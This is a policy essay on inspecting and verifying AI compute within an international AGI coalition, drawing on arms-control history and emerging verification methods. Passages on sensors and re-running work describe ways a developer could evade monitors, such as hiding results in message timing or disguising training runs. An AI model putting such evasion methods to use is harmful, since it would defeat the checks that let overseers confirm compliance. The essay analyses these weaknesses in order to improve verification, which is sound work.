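Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly advise dividing up information so that few people know all of it. At the highest levels of security, this means isolated facilities, government vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A founder that restricted its own researchers in this way could reasonably object to letting foreign officials question them.

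Equal access would also expose founders more than entrants without a frontier AI developer, which have few AI secrets to steal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in safety research, where a leading state may refuse to cooperate because its rival would gain more. The paper also warns that cooperation could let a rival put backdoors in shared equipment. It still considers verification research one of the better areas for rivals to cooperate on. However, a state can help design inspections without agreeing to host them.

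### Why is arms control rare?

Arms races are expensive, and both sides could save money by agreeing on limits. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, since a state could remove the fear by letting the other side look. They argue that the looking is often what makes agreement impossible:

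1. A state that accepts limits may be tempted to break them, so the other side needs a good enough chance of catching it. This sets a minimum level of monitoring.
2. Monitoring also reveals other things, such as weak defences or the layout of a base.
3. If it reveals too much, the monitoring state may gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. This sets a maximum.
4. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring will satisfy both sides.

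The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to later payoffs, a state will comply if

[p + m(1 − p)] × r ≥ p × g − k

where p is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, m is the chance that monitors detect an attempt, and r is the reward for compliance that a cheat would lose. The gain from success, compared with being caught and punished, is g, and the attempt costs k. Suppose p is 20%, r is 10, g is 30 and k is 1. Monitors then need at least a 37.5% chance of detecting an attempt. If success is worth 35 instead of 30, they need 50%.

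The formula assumes that a successful cheater reveals its new weapon at once to gain leverage. A founder that secretly trained a better model might keep it hidden and use it for research, so monitors would probably have to do better than the formula implies.

States can agree to limit weapons without inspections if outsiders can see enough to check compliance. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies and newspapers could easily count them. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Verifying a limit on aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because its military stores were low. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France how little Britain's promise of protection was worth.

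States can also agree to inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit missile sites anywhere at any time, then decided that this would put its own secrets at too much risk. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections, and American officials accepted that these might miss some violations. Coe and Vaynman also expect agreement to be easier when both sides trust a third party to inspect, when remote sensing improves, or when both societies are fairly open.

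Counting the chips in a huge data centre is relatively easy, somewhat like counting battleships. Checking what the chips compute is harder, more like looking for bombers in a civilian aircraft factory, because the same chips can train permitted and forbidden models, and the owner's secrets are on the machines. The danger also depends on the inspector's nationality. A Dutch inspector would be unlikely to help plan an attack on an American data centre, but a Chinese inspector's government might want information that could help it plan one.

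### What would each check reveal?

The table shows what a hostile government could learn if the checks had no special protections for secrets.

| Check | Weights | Algorithms | Military uses | Sites to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership declaration | Nothing | Nothing | Size of military stocks, if included | Locations and sizes |
| Use declaration | Possibly the whole file | Possibly the code and data | What the armed forces are training | Little more |
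| Chip tracking | Nothing, unless the device is compromised | Nothing, unless the device is compromised | Deliveries to military sites | Up-to-date locations |
| Site visit | Little, unless someone plants a device | Fragments from screens and conversations | Perhaps who uses the building | Layout, power and cooling |
| Review of training code | How to train a similar model | Nearly everything | Often clear from the data | Little |
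| Staff interviews | How the company guards them | Potentially a lot | Whatever staff reveal | Some details of security |

Baker and colleagues consider ownership declarations much less sensitive than use declarations because a list of data centres is not very useful to a competitor. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

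The comparison with missile silos is a good answer to a founder that refuses to disclose anything, but it probably makes disclosure look safer than it is. Satellites could already find the silos, and attacking them risked nuclear war. A state might expect to get away with sabotaging a data centre, and MIRI's draft would let members attack a former member's data centres in some circumstances. Still, the largest sites are already public knowledge. A declaration would mostly add smaller and military sites, and a founder could seek special treatment for the military ones and still declare the rest.

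Use declarations could be far more damaging. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, they would include weights, training code, and data from training and use, which is most of what a developer wants to protect. (The scheme relies on technology that would let inspectors test this material without reading it.)

A simpler declaration would give away less. If a founder reported using 50,000 H100s for 90 days on one run, anyone could calculate that it took about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A competitor might then guess how capable the model was and when it would be released, but could not copy it. Somebody would still have to check that the founder had used the chips as reported.

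Chip tracking reveals where chips go, so a delivery to an air base would suggest a military use. The tracking device itself may be a greater worry. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could use verification mechanisms for harmful ends. A founder that designs the devices has less to fear from them than a joining state that must install them, as China's suspicion of Nvidia's H20 chip illustrates.

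Site visits are possible with present methods but take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Inspectors can count chips and compare serial numbers without logging in to anything. The visit would still reveal the building's layout, which could help a saboteur, and a cloud data centre might have an intelligence agency among its customers. Baker finds that states accepted similar risks in nuclear arms control, where inspectors and their equipment sometimes came close to sensitive information.

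The founders' objection is strongest against code review. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say valuable algorithms are often compact and easy to transfer, so a skilled reviewer could remember one without copying anything. Scher and colleagues would bind staff to confidentiality and make leaks a crime. That might deter someone from selling a secret, but an inspector's own government is unlikely to punish them for bringing home a secret it asked for.

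Even if interviewers asked only narrow questions, such as whether an employee had worked on an undeclared training run, a foreign government would learn who worked on what, and perhaps who was unhappy enough to recruit. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that spying through people was highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

Founders therefore have good security reasons to limit who can read their code, but much weaker reasons to refuse to declare their chips or let anyone count them. Counting alone, though, would not protect entrants against a secret training run in a known data centre.

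### Would a larger coalition leak more?

Each government that sends inspectors or receives their reports is another possible source of leaks. Suppose each has a 2% chance of leaking a founder's secrets in a given year, and the chances are independent. With n governments, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

The founders' risk is about 4% with two governments, 17% with nine and 45% with thirty. It keeps growing as members join, while the thirtieth team of inspectors will probably find little that the first twenty-nine missed. A hostile intelligence service could also target whichever member protected the reports worst, instead of breaking into the founders' own systems.

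The calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because a second leak of the same secret does much less harm than the first. It also assumes that every new member gets access, whereas a single international inspectorate could serve fifty members with much the same staff as it used for ten. The members would have to trust that inspectorate, and Coe and Vaynman warn that a third party may be biased or infiltrated by one side's spies.

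The risk to a founder depends more on what other governments receive than on how many receive it. A founder could probably tolerate thirty governments having a list of its data centres, but giving them all its training code would be very dangerous. Entrants' own declarations would also reach more readers as the coalition grew.

### The UN inspections in Iraq

Entrants would have to let in inspectors too, possibly from countries with far better intelligence services than their own. The UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s show what could go wrong.

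After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid evidence, so the inspectors began to eavesdrop on the security units they thought were hiding it. TIME reported in 1999 that some inspectors carried radio scanners from Israeli intelligence in their backpacks, and that Britain helped decipher the recordings.

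The United States then took over part of the listening. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes press reports from January 1999 that the operation had given Washington information on Saddam Hussein's security services, which helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month. The Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept other material. Officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspections and denied that it was part of an effort to overthrow Saddam, according to Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*.

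A more serious allegation followed in March, when The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this operation reportedly had nothing to do with banned weapons and that UNSCOM did not know about it. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed.

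The evidence for the hidden antennas comes from unnamed officials, so it is weaker than the evidence for the operation the administration confirmed. Iraq was also a defeated enemy forced to accept inspections, and a founder would have less reason to spy on an ally that joined voluntarily. But the method would work against an ally too. MIRI's draft suggests tamper-proof cameras in data centres, and an entrant would want to know who built them and what else they could record.

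Even an entrant with no advanced AI could lose a lot, because its data centres might hold tax records, police files or military messages. A founder's inspectors could learn where these were and how to reach them. In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees where possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would run their own verification efforts, so entrants would face an arrangement closer to the one the panel wanted to avoid.

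Iraq also shows how others can misread a refusal. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam mostly obstructed visits to places related to his personal security, including his palaces. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected him, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his protection. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction as evidence that it still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. An American founder that turned inspectors away from a data centre might likewise be protecting legitimate secrets, and entrants would have no good way to tell.

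### How well do AI developers protect their secrets now?

An exemption protects secrets only if spies cannot get them some other way. On RAND's five-level scale for the security of model weights, a developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by the best state hackers, and level 5 might stop most of their top-priority ones.

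OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times about recent security reviews. Faisal (2026) summarises the newspaper's 4 December report in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an assessment from earlier in the year, also puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. It lists several lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 the company accidentally exposed source code for its coding tool, and in April unauthorised users reached its Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

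Level 5 is a long way off. The first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out only in May.

Developers are trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they have been recruiting former intelligence staff. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying this is mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

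Refusing inspections would not stop some abilities from leaking, because other developers can copy them by training on a model's outputs, a method called distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three American security agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this with American models.

Amodei also writes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, the best-placed thief would currently gain about a year at most, although the lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research.

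An exemption from inspections would become more valuable to the founders as their security improved. Suppose hackers have a 30% chance of stealing a founder's weights in a given year, and admitting inspectors adds a separate 5% chance of theft. The total risk rises only to 33.5%. If the founder improves its security until hackers have a 2% chance, the same inspectors raise the total to 6.9%, more than triple the risk without them. A founder at level 5 could therefore make a much better case against intrusive inspections than one at level 3.

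The reported reviews cover two American companies, and Chinese developers may be better or worse protected. Entrants would need to know how secure any founder holding the project's weights was, since a theft would harm entrants too. A founder with poor security might not want entrants to find out, much as Britain did not want France to see its empty stores.

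## Can founders be inspected without giving away their secrets?

Founders would have much less reason to refuse inspections if inspectors could answer one agreed question and learn little else. Nuclear powers and chemical companies have accepted inspections designed this way. Data centres are harder to inspect this way because the secrets are on the same machines that inspectors need to check.

### How did the United States and Russia inspect each other?

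The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union each station inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans were at Votkinsk in Russia, which had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like it from outside. They had no right to enter the production halls, but they could stop any vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20, measure its load and X-ray part of the missile. A few times a year they could also look inside a missile's canister. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The arrangement lasted nearly 13 years and let each side see what left the other's plant without learning how the plant worked.

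New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011, relied more on short visits. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, a pace both kept until the pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Every missile had its own identifying number, and the two governments told each other how many missiles they had and where they were. Inspectors at a missile base chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. The hosts could also examine the inspectors' equipment. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, has spoken of many years of having strategic forces "laid bare to the other side".

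A chip register with random checks of the racks would work in much the same way. Inspectors would learn whether a declared number was correct, but very little about the chips themselves.

The two governments agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and the inspections never resumed. When the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, Russia refused, according to NTI. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* reported his explanation that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) gives problems with how the treaty was working as another reason. Russia promised to respect the treaty's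 limits but stopped carrying out its verification rules, and the United States later withheld its own notifications in response.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the treaty's warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspectors might have settled whether it did by opening some missiles, but by then they had been away for four years.

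Matching rights made inspections acceptable to two countries that had thousands of warheads aimed at each other, but did not keep the inspectors in place once the wider relationship collapsed. Each side's main remedy was to withhold its own cooperation, and that did not bring Russia back. A small entrant to an AGI project would have even less leverage, since a founder with hundreds of data centres would lose little if it could no longer inspect the entrant's ten. The pandemic pause also suggests that any suspension of inspections should end on a fixed date unless both sides renew it.

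### What does the Chemical Weapons Convention allow?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better model for a project with many members because all its parties have the same duties. Each must declare relevant chemical sites and accept routine inspections. Any party can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on another's territory, although under *Article IX* states should first try, whenever possible, to resolve their doubts by exchanging information.

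A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it, according to *Executive Council*, a page by the OPCW, which runs the inspections. The council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection would take 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. Under MIRI's draft AI agreement, one founder's veto would be enough to block an inspection.

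The Convention protects secrets through managed access, which lets the host shield anything unrelated to the suspected violation. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether a banned chemical is present, or ask the inspectors to search only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

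Most of these measures would work for counting chips. A founder could turn off the screens, cover equipment unrelated to AI, and let inspectors pick which racks to open. The measures would work less well for detecting a secret training run. Inspectors can check a chemical plant with its computers logged off because the evidence is in the tanks and pipes. In a data centre, the evidence of a secret training run is on the computers, so managed access cannot easily reveal the violation while protecting the founder's secrets.

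### How did the United States limit its own inspections?

Congress made the equal duties less equal when it wrote them into American law, in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. Three of its provisions matter most here, and all three are still in Title 22 of the U.S. Code:

- The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The Convention lets a host shield parts of a site, but it gives no right to refuse a challenge inspection.
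- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.
- If a site's owner withholds consent to a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause.

The warrant rule could stop an inspection even if the president supported it. A foreign government might have good reason for suspicion but be unable to show its evidence to an American court without exposing a spy. For a data centre, the obvious equivalent of the ban on exporting samples would be a rule that no data may leave the country. Inspectors would then have to do all their analysis on equipment in the United States.

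Other parts of the law are easier to defend. Before routine inspections, the government and the inspectorate can agree which areas, computers and records are off limits. The 1998 act excluded research data unless the Convention required access to it, and it required an FBI agent to accompany each team. A company that believes an inspector leaked its secrets can sue the United States for compensation. Once the company makes a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. The inspector can face American sanctions for at least ten years. A joint AGI project could copy these rules, though compensation would not restore a founder's technical lead if its model weights leaked.

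Any member could pass similar exceptions, and a treaty that looked reciprocal would then depend on dozens of national laws. Before joining an AGI project, a state would need to see the founders' laws as well as the agreement.

No challenge inspection has taken place anywhere since the Convention took effect, so no country has used one to test the American exceptions. OPCW (2025) notes that successive review conferences have asked the inspectorate's staff to stay ready for one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses environmental security expert Paul Walker's question of why the United States, if it knew enough about Syria's chemical sites to bomb them in April 2018, did not ask for an inspection first.

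Governments may fear that an inspection will find nothing or that the target will retaliate by requesting one itself. Whatever the reason, a right that nobody has used in almost thirty years probably deters less than it appears to. Most of the verification in an AI agreement would probably also come from routine inspections, which do not require anyone to make an accusation.

### What could replace an inspector at the keyboard?

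*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses three complementary approaches, which depend roughly on people (oversight-based), mathematics (proof-based) and equipment in the data centre (infrastructure-based). The paper notes that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

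| Method | What it can show | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code and data on site | Whether they match the founder's description | Everything they read | Usable now |
| Checking racks at random | Whether the registered chips are there | The building and its hardware | Usable now |
| Sensors on the power supply | Whether chips seem to be doing undeclared work | Little, if the sensors report only alarms | Laboratory tests |
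| Re-running samples of work | Whether declared work gives the recorded results | Whether the results match | Small pilots |
| Cryptographic proofs | Whether a precise claim is true | Only the answer | Needs research at this scale |

Some of these methods check a founder's declared work, and others look for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues argue that states need to do both. A founder could prove that its declared model passed every safety test while training an undeclared one elsewhere.

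### Reading code without taking it away

A founder could let reviewers read its training code on a machine with no network connection, in a guarded room where phones and copying were banned. They would leave with an agreed form that answered a few questions, such as whether the code matched the declared training run. This needs no new technology, but reviewers could still remember the algorithms they read.

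Software could check the code instead. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how this could work in a US–China agreement. One country would run an agreed checking program on its private data, and the other would see only the result and evidence that the right program ran on the right data.

One version uses an enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how each side could check one before putting any secrets inside:

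1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages.
2. As the enclave starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software and signs a report listing them.
3. Each side checks that the signature came from a genuine chip, that the report is new, and that the fingerprints match the software both agreed to run.

Neither side has to take the other's word for the result, but both must trust the manufacturer. That is a serious problem if a founder's companies make the chips, as China's suspicion of Nvidia's H20 showed. Baker and colleagues say that some security features of this kind are already common in AI chips. But they also say that untrusted suppliers pose severe challenges and that owners might have to replace insecure chips.

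### Checking racks at random

Checking the hardware is much simpler. A founder gives inspectors the register for a site, they choose racks after they arrive, and they compare the serial numbers. If a share p of the racks does not match the register, checking k racks will find at least one mismatch with a probability of about

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

To have a 95% chance of finding a mismatch, inspectors would need to check about 60 racks if 5% of all racks were wrong, 300 if 1% were wrong, and 3,000 if 0.1% were wrong. These numbers barely depend on the total number of racks. Founder A in the invented coalition has 10 million chips, which would fill about 312,000 racks at 32 chips per rack. Inspectors could therefore have the same 95% chance of finding a 0.1% discrepancy, or 10,000 chips, by checking about 1% of the racks.

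Inspectors would have to draw those racks from all of A's 200 sites, which would take far more travel than 20 visits a year. One mismatch would not prove cheating, since technicians replace broken chips and forget to update records. The method also cannot find chips that A never registered and keeps somewhere else. But it reveals almost nothing about models or algorithms, and entrants could accept the same procedure.

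### Sensors on the power supply

Training a model draws electricity in a different pattern from answering users' questions, so a sensor clamped to a chip's supply cable can help inspectors tell which task the chip is doing without reading any data.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip could reveal undeclared training. Kimpson recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a model for users, then used software to flag anything that looked different, so the method needs no examples of cheating. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 bursts of training, some only about five seconds long, that were hidden among ordinary requests. Its median delay was three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

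That would be a low rate for one chip, but a data centre with 50,000 chips would produce about 136,000 false alarms a day at the same rate, too many for inspectors to manage. They could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run uses thousands of chips together, but Kimpson did not test a cluster. The experiment also used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody adjusted their disguises in response to the detector.

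The method also depends on founders recording only permitted work. Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one kind of disguised training completely, though it still caught nearly all ordinary training. An inspector who tested it with an ordinary training run would have thought it was working. So founders would have to let inspectors supervise the recording closely, which is some of the intrusion the sensor is supposed to avoid.

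*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) instead gave software labelled examples of training and other work. According to Kimpson, the software identified training with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar types of model. It caught only 48–88% of training disguised in one way, but adding a second test raised this to at least 98%. Both studies used an H200 provided by Amodo, an engineering company developing verification equipment, so it would be useful for others to repeat them on different hardware.

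Power sensors can leak secrets too. Researchers have used magnetic signals from a chip to work out the structure of the neural network running on it. A founder would want any sensor to send out only an alarm and not the raw recording, and both sides would need to examine the device to confirm this. They could build a batch of sensors together, take apart a random sample and install the rest.

### Re-running samples of the work

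The most ambitious proposals would check a founder's computing without showing the inspectors any of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed the equipment for collecting the evidence. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, combines similar equipment with a way to check it:

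1. Devices on every cable into and out of the data centre turn the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the original.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes and nothing else, while the founder keeps the data. The founder can watch the line that carries the hashes, to make sure no secrets go out with them.
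3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the founder has to put the matching data into a sealed computing cluster. It cannot substitute different data because the hashes would not match.
4. The cluster runs the declared work again and reports only what both sides agreed it would report, such as whether the results match.

The devices would check what leaves the building, as the inspectors at the Votkinsk gate did without entering the production halls. A founder could hide the results of a secret training run in the timing of ordinary messages or in unused parts of their labels, so the devices would also change the timing and rewrite the labels with random numbers that both sides help to generate. This would make it hard to get the results out but would not prevent the secret run. Cankaya and colleagues are working on further devices for the cables between chips.

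The amount of checking could be small. By one calculation, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching a founder that misreported 0.1% of its records. For Founder A, 0.1% of all its computing equals the work of 10,000 chips. Re-running 0.1% of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would take 1,000 H100s about a month, so the sealed cluster could be tiny compared with the data centres it checked.

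The hard part is building a cluster that the founder trusts not to leak secrets and the inspectors trust to report accurately. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single way to rule out hidden sabotage in a chip made by a highly capable opponent, so their design avoids any processor that both sides must trust. For the sealed cluster, the working draft proposes running the same check on several machines from different suppliers and comparing the results. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre for such checks, possibly on neutral ground, though founders may prefer the working draft's rule that confidential data never leaves the monitored site.

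Re-running work also produces ambiguous results, because the same AI computation can give slightly different numbers each time, and a mismatch could also come from a software bug or a faulty memory chip. Inspectors can't punish every mismatch without accusing innocent members, but excusing every mismatch would let a cheat blame the equipment. *A system overview* says the parties need to agree in advance how to investigate, with each step revealing more until they know whether the mismatch was an error or cheating. A serious dispute might eventually require a founder to show people the data itself.

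### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a founder could publish a hash of its model and later prove that the hashed model scored below an agreed limit on a test for dangerous abilities. An inspector could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. This would not require a sealed cluster or trust in any chip manufacturer.

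Dong's commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, says cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This is true in principle, and in practice for small enough computations. But producing the proof takes much more computing than the original work, which is a serious obstacle for models that are already expensive to train and run. *A system overview* treats these proofs as a backup, to be used if they mature.

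Even a perfect proof covers only the computation the founder chose to prove, so it cannot show that the founder has no other models or chips. Inspectors would still need to count the hardware and account for how its computing time was used.

### What have tests in 2026 shown?

The first tests outside the laboratory are only beginning. Lucid Computing, a start-up that develops verification technology, is setting up a trial at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The trial will use two servers with 16 H100 chips between them to check where the chips are, how they are being used and which model they are running. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company says that the institute will choose the attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and that the results will be public even if the system fails.

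Lucid says that the system will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. One target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. That would be a good result for a trial, but 10% of Founder A's computing is equivalent to a million H100s, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about a month. Errors would partly cancel out across many sites, unless the founder found a way to push them all in the same direction.

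Amodo is building a pilot system that re-runs samples of work, using network devices on a rack of H200s. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. The companies that would have to host inspectors may therefore be more open to inspection than their governments, though supporting research commits them to very little.

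Amodo found good progress on the algorithms but much less on turning them into working systems, according to Lucid Computing's summary of its assessment. The security of the re-running servers, the installation of network devices and physical inspections were behind schedule, and no one had started trying to break the re-running systems. Both companies would benefit from more funding for this work, but suppliers have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own field.

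### Which checks could founders accept now?

Founders could declare their chips and let inspectors check racks at random under managed access. Neither measure needs new technology. Most of a founder's chips are likely to be in commercial data centres, and military sites could have special arrangements.

Founders could also protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider methods that rely on people the readiest to use, and suggest limiting whistleblowing to specified violations and keeping reports out of public view. An employee could then tell the inspectorate about an undeclared training run without handing over the code. This works best when a secret run needs hundreds of staff, because one of them is more likely to report it, and may fail against a small, loyal team. Interviews are similarly easy to arrange, but they expose more information and depend on catching people who lie.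 The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protections among its options and warns that companies' own reports do not replace outside verification.

A founder could start by showing inspectors material that is useful to them but less valuable to competitors than its best code, such as safety test results or records of when each cluster was in use.

The project's own data centres may be easier to check than the founders' private ones. Harack and colleagues find that agreements to pool resources can be verified today, because joint institutions usually give members enough information to show that nobody is misusing their contributions. Network devices and a sealed cluster would also be easier to build into a new data centre than to add to one already full of customers' work. But entrants would still learn nothing about chips outside the project.

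Continuous checks on what those outside chips compute need further research. Founders have good reason to refuse them for now, because faulty devices could leak secrets from thousands of servers and still miss the cheating they were meant to find. Entrants have the same reason to refuse, so a founder that considers a sensor too risky for its own servers should not require an entrant to install it.

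Founders could agree now to host trials on a few racks and let outsiders attack the equipment, which would show sooner whether the methods work. Even so, Harack and colleagues' five years would run until about 2030, and a project might build AGI before then. Until the methods are ready, a joining state could learn how many chips a founder had declared, but it would have to rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and its own spies to learn what those chips were computing.

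## Do unequal checks weaken a coalition's legitimacy?

Founders might have good security reasons to refuse some inspections, and entrants might still call the refusal unfair. Even if the entrants are wrong, their belief could make them cooperate less. A coalition therefore has to consider both whether its checks are fair and whether members think they are. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) similarly distinguishes normative legitimacy, which an institution has if it meets moral standards such as justice, from sociological legitimacy, which it has if people believe that it uses its authority appropriately. An institution can have one without the other, since a government may resent a fair rule that burdens it heavily or accept an unfair one because it wants the benefits.

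### Should rule-makers follow their own rules?

A founder that inspects others but exempts itself benefits from their compliance without accepting the same burden. It also judges its own conduct, since nobody else can find out whether it kept the rules. Its refusal to be inspected gives joining states a reason to doubt that the inspections are harmless, since the founders designed them and know best what they might expose.

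The usual reply is that checks should depend on risk. The IAEA puts far more work into inspecting Japan, which has a large nuclear industry, than a country with one research reactor, and few people call this unfair. Both countries have the same duties, and the second would get more inspections if it built more reactors. An AGI project could, for example, make one inspection a year for every 100,000 H100-equivalents. In the hypothetical coalition described earlier, inspectors would then visit Founder A 100 times a year, Founder B ten times and Entrant C twice.

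Risk can therefore justify unequal checks, but it justifies exempting founders only if founding status indicates lower risk. It may to some extent, because founders would probably choose partners they already trust, and might have watched each other's export controls and security for years. They would know less about a later applicant, which might be joining mainly to obtain technology. These are good reasons to examine a new member's security before giving it model weights. But founders have most of the chips and expertise, so trust and familiarity are poor reasons to worry less about a secret training run by one of them.

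A state's founding status also stays the same when the risk it poses changes. Voters might replace a founder's government with one that has very different aims, while an entrant might run its data centres faultlessly for ten years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same problem. It recognises a state as nuclear-armed only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date was a practical way to close the list, but it does not measure how dangerous a state is. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

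One way to test an unequal rule is to write it without naming any country and see whether it can be defended on safety grounds. "Any state that stores the weights below a certain security standard gets extra inspections" passes, even if it affects only entrants at first. Written this way, an exemption for the founders would give the fewest inspections to the states with the most chips, which would be hard to defend.

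Paying for the project and taking the early risks is a good reason to give founders more of the profits, and perhaps more votes, but not to exempt them from checks, because it does not make their promises easier to believe. An entrant's agreement to the terms also does little to justify the exemption if the entrant signed only because the founders controlled its supply of chips.

Reciprocity can also lead founders to write weak rules. The Biological Weapons Convention gives its members the same basic duties but has no formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposed verification method over concerns about proprietary information. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while party to the treaty, until defectors exposed the programme. An entrant that cares about safety might reasonably prefer unequal checks to equal rules that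 nobody verifies.

### How much do people care about equal treatment?

Research suggests that unequal treatment damages the reputation of international institutions. Dellmuth and colleagues cite Tana Johnson's finding that international organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. They also attribute the International Criminal Court's low standing among many African governments to the perception that it holds African leaders to a different standard. Burundi left the court in 2017, but the court's prosecutor was already examining violence by Burundi's own government, which shows how hard it can be to separate a complaint about fairness from a wish to escape scrutiny.

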